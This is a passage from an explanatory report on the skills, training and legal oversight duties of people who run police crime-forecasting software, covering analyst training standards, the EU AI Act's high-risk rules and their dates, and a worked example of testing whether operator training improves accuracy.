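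The standards are more useful on how to work with AI. They require a human to oversee the tools, document the model's limitations and watch for automation bias. They also require that someone else can reproduce the analysis later. If an officer reclassifies a burglary as property damage three days after a burglary alert, rerunning the software may produce no alert. The department therefore has to save the software's settings and the data as they stood on the morning of the forecast.

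The standards also require analysts to verify all data, or have someone verify them, before treating them as accurate. An operator can't do this for every burglary report, because a detective may need longer to establish the facts than the alert lasts. More realistically, the standards let analysts note any doubts about the data in the product itself instead. They also ask analysts to separate facts from judgements and state how confident they are. PRECOBS departments fell short of this when they gave patrol officers a map with no sign of the operator's doubts.

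The association relies on review by other analysts and feedback from recipients to evaluate an analyst's work. Feedback can be badly misleading, as it was at the Dutch station where managers praised forecasts that came largely from a spreadsheet. The association also lists accuracy and independent validation among the ways to judge performance, but it doesn't explain how to measure a forecast's accuracy.

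The evidence better supports its advice that certificates should recognise knowledge, skills and behaviour instead of years in the job. In Cambridgeshire, years in the job made no visible difference to how well officers knew their worst streets.

### How much statistics analysts learn

*Building a Crime Analyst*, from Police Chief Magazine, describes how the definition of an analyst varies between American police agencies and even between offices in the same agency. The federal government has tried to create a common career path for crime and intelligence analysts through the Global Justice Information Sharing Initiative's *Analyst Professional Development Road Map* (2019), but its requirements are only recommendations.

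Under the road map, a new analyst can qualify with a four-year degree, with a two-year degree and two years of experience in research, analysis and intelligence, or with four years of such experience and no degree. Long service on patrol doesn't obviously count as that experience, so police insiders have no automatic advantage. Statisticians don't have one either, because the degree can be in any subject.

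The road map's basic course again lasts 40 hours. Methods and tools of analysis get 16 hours, covering subjects including crime patterns, links between people, phone records and financial records. Statistics shares another four to eight hours with report writing, oral presentations and graphics. An equal split would give statistics one or two hours. The detailed topic list for that part of the course mentions only reports, briefings and courtroom testimony, so an instructor who followed it closely could leave statistics out.

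An hour of training would be enough to explain why burglary usually falls after a very bad month, but not to teach operators how to design a comparison group and work out how long the comparison has to run.

Forecasting first appears at the intermediate level, as one of eight kinds of analysis. Analysts at this level who have a four-year degree are expected to have at least three years of experience. They also learn to assess cause and effect and to test hypotheses. The road map's method for testing hypotheses, the analysis of competing hypotheses, compares explanations against the evidence. It helps an operator decide whether a burglary looks more like the work of a professional or a former partner, but it can't show whether a year of alerts was better than chance.

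The advanced level requires expertise in at least one subject, such as burglary, and at least eight years of experience for analysts with a four-year degree. The supervisory level requires no more experience than the intermediate one, but supervisors also manage other analysts. An analyst could therefore reach the top of this career path without learning to test a forecast.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, accredits analysts through its Intelligence Professionalisation Programme. The International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts presents this as a way to ensure that analysts in different agencies have shown the same knowledge and proficiency. That would make it easier for forces to share an analyst or hire one from a neighbour. But a force can't tell from the accreditation how much statistics an analyst knows, and even analysts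 trained in statistics may not use it. The analysts in northern England who had taken a six-month course that included statistical programming weren't using the new techniques a year later.

The Dutch police left the modelling of CAS to data scientists, while the intelligence officers who explained its forecasts learned largely on the job. Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *Samenwerken met politiemachines* (working with police machines) summarises a Dutch article that recommends learning on the job. The article argues that police need data and software skills as well as legal and ethical knowledge, and that they learn these best by using AI for their actual tasks in operational teams.

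Learning on the job works best if someone on the team can correct mistakes, but the Dutch intelligence officers rarely saw the data scientists. A statistician who joined them one morning a month could have shown them how to identify the main reasons for a forecast.

### Which forecasts count as high-risk in the European Union

None of these training standards is legally binding. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, requires competent operators, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

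Five police uses are on the high-risk list:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

(Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act bans software that predicts a person's offending from profiling or personality traits alone.)

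Forecasts about places aren't on the Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the three uses involving risk and profiling do not cover the mapping of locations. The Commission gives the example of software that predicts where and when burglaries are likely, which is not on the list as long as the forecast isn't tied to identifiable people. SKALA uses data on the social make-up of neighbourhoods, but it would probably fall outside the list too, because this data describes groups rather than individuals.

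PRECOBS differs slightly because it starts from the behaviour of one unknown burglar. The Commission's closest example is a program that links crimes by time, place and method, then issues alerts and forecasts of further offences. The Commission seems to exclude this program too, since the forecasts don't point to a particular person.

The EU AI Act might not apply to PRECOBS at all. Software has to meet the Act's definition of an AI system before it can be high-risk, as datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The introduction to the Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and the rules in PRECOBS are fixed.

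A burglary forecast can end up on the list if the software also estimates which known burglars are likely to strike in the marked area, because it is then assessing people's risk of offending. The European Commission explains that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a provider can't avoid the rules simply by requiring an operator to approve the output.

The focus on intended purpose could exclude systems whose forecasts staff later link to individuals. At the Dutch station, the intelligence officers sometimes added a suspect's name and photograph to a CAS forecast by hand before it reached managers. CAS would probably still have stayed off the list, because the software itself assessed only places.

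The case for treating people and places differently is that a mistake about a person can seriously harm that person. The Commission gives the example of someone threatened by a violent partner. If the software underestimates the danger and police rely on it too much, they may withhold protection. A mistaken burglary alert usually wastes some patrol time, and its effects are spread over everyone in the area.

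A drug forecast that keeps sending officers to the same neighbourhood may lead to hundreds of stops over several years without naming anyone. The Act classifies software by what it assesses, so the number of people its mistakes affect doesn't affect the classification. The guidelines are still a draft and wouldn't be binding, so the details could change, but the list is part of the law.

### Competence, training and authority

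Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It doesn't specify a degree, a number of training hours or a professional background, so a police officer, a statistician or a trained clerk could qualify.

Article 14, which covers the design of the system, gives a better idea of what competence means. The overseer should be able to:

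- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The overseer of a tool that scores the risk of domestic violence would need to know which reports the score uses and what a high score means in practice, which is mostly data literacy. They would also need the domain knowledge to recognise when a report has left out something important, such as a threat that the victim mentioned only to a social worker. If noticing that the system isn't working properly includes noticing that its scores have become less accurate over the past year, somebody also needs the statistical expertise to measure their accuracy.

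PRECOBS operators had the authority to reject alerts, but many weren't sure they dared to use it. If the same thing happened with a high-risk system, the police might formally meet the requirement to give the overseer authority, even though that person approved nearly everything. A department could check for this by comparing how often commanders challenge rejections with how often they challenge approvals.

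Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret their output. Such a duty would also have helped the Dutch intelligence officers who asked for the top three reasons behind a forecast, but the Act would not have imposed it on the developers of CAS, because CAS was place-based.

The Act has a much weaker rule on AI literacy for staff who use other AI systems, including place-based ones. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that support its development, partly because the stricter rule burdened small companies. A German force that offers its SKALA users a short course on AI might comply even if they can't spot a bad forecast afterwards.

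### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force less than a week before that date postponed them, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Under Article 113 of the amended Act, they will apply to the listed police uses from 2 December 2027.

Systems already in use by then can have longer to comply. datalawgy gives 2 August 2030 as the final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but an older system has to comply sooner if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. So in late 2026, police in the European Union don't yet have to meet the Act's requirement for competent overseers, even for software that assesses people.

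The Act doesn't bind Swiss or British police in their own countries. Many of the best-described operators worked in Switzerland, and the Philadelphia and Los Angeles trials took place under American law. The way these departments chose their operators is therefore not evidence of what the Act would require or whether its requirements work.

### Which skills one person can hold

The standards and the law usually describe a single analyst or overseer, but the work involves tasks that need different skills. The table below lists five of these tasks.

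| Task | Skill it needs | One person or a team? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a record | Domain knowledge, especially of offence codes and common reporting mistakes | One person can do it, and a second who reads the report separately will catch more |
| Judging a model | Statistical expertise, with advice on how police produce the data | A central team that several forces can share |
| Overriding an alert | Domain knowledge, data literacy and the authority to say no | One person, who records the reason |
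| Explaining an alert | Domain knowledge, clear writing and enough statistics to find the main reasons | One person for simple rules, usually two for a model with many predictors |
| Evaluating results | Statistical expertise and independence from those who ran the software and ordered the patrols | A central team or outside researchers, using the operators' records |

The same operator should check records and override alerts. An operator who has just learned from a detective that the burglar is in custody is the best person to stop the alert, and passing the decision to someone else would only cause delay. Both tasks come up every day, so they have to be done locally or by someone with good local contacts.

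Whether an operator can explain an alert alone depends on the software. A PRECOBS operator usually can, but the operator of a system like CAS needs a breakdown of the forecast from the data scientists. If the software produced that breakdown automatically, one person with some training could probably explain the alert.

Some people could do all five tasks. An analyst with a statistics degree and ten years' experience reading burglary reports may be better at each task than most specialists. But this analyst shouldn't be the only person to evaluate the results, because they would be judging their own overrides. Even an honest evaluator has to decide which alerts to count and how to treat doubtful cases, and can easily make those choices in their own favour. The analyst could evaluate another department's alerts instead.

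Dividing the work also creates a risk that nobody does a particular task. A central team may assume that local operators are checking the records, while the operators assume the team has already removed bad ones. The department needs to name one person for each task and keep a record of what that person did. This would take less effort than looking for a candidate with every skill in the table.

### Does training make operators more accurate?

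Neither the intelligence analysts' association nor the American road map gives figures showing that 40 hours of training makes an analyst more accurate than 20 hours or none. The association describes its standards as practices that have proved successful, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between trained and untrained analysts. The effect of the two-day PRECOBS course is also hard to judge, because its students were mostly existing police staff and any good decisions they made could be due to earlier experience.

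Police forces could test a course by randomly choosing which operators take it first, then giving all operators the same set of past alerts to review. They would have to count the good alerts that operators reject as well as the bad ones they catch, because a course on software errors could simply make operators more suspicious of all alerts.

For example, suppose there are 60 alerts, and detectives later established that 15 of them came from incidents that weren't real burglaries:

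| | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| Bad alerts rejected | 9 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Good alerts rejected | 9 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Share of accepted alerts that were bad | 14% | 14% |

The trained operators rejected two more bad alerts than the untrained operators, but they also rejected 12 more good ones, and the alerts they accepted were no more reliable. Rejecting a random third of the alerts that the untrained operators accepted would have had the same result. A vendor could still advertise the two additional bad alerts caught as a success.

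A department with three to six operators is too small for such a test, so several departments would have to take part. They should repeat the test after a year to see whether the operators still use what they learned.
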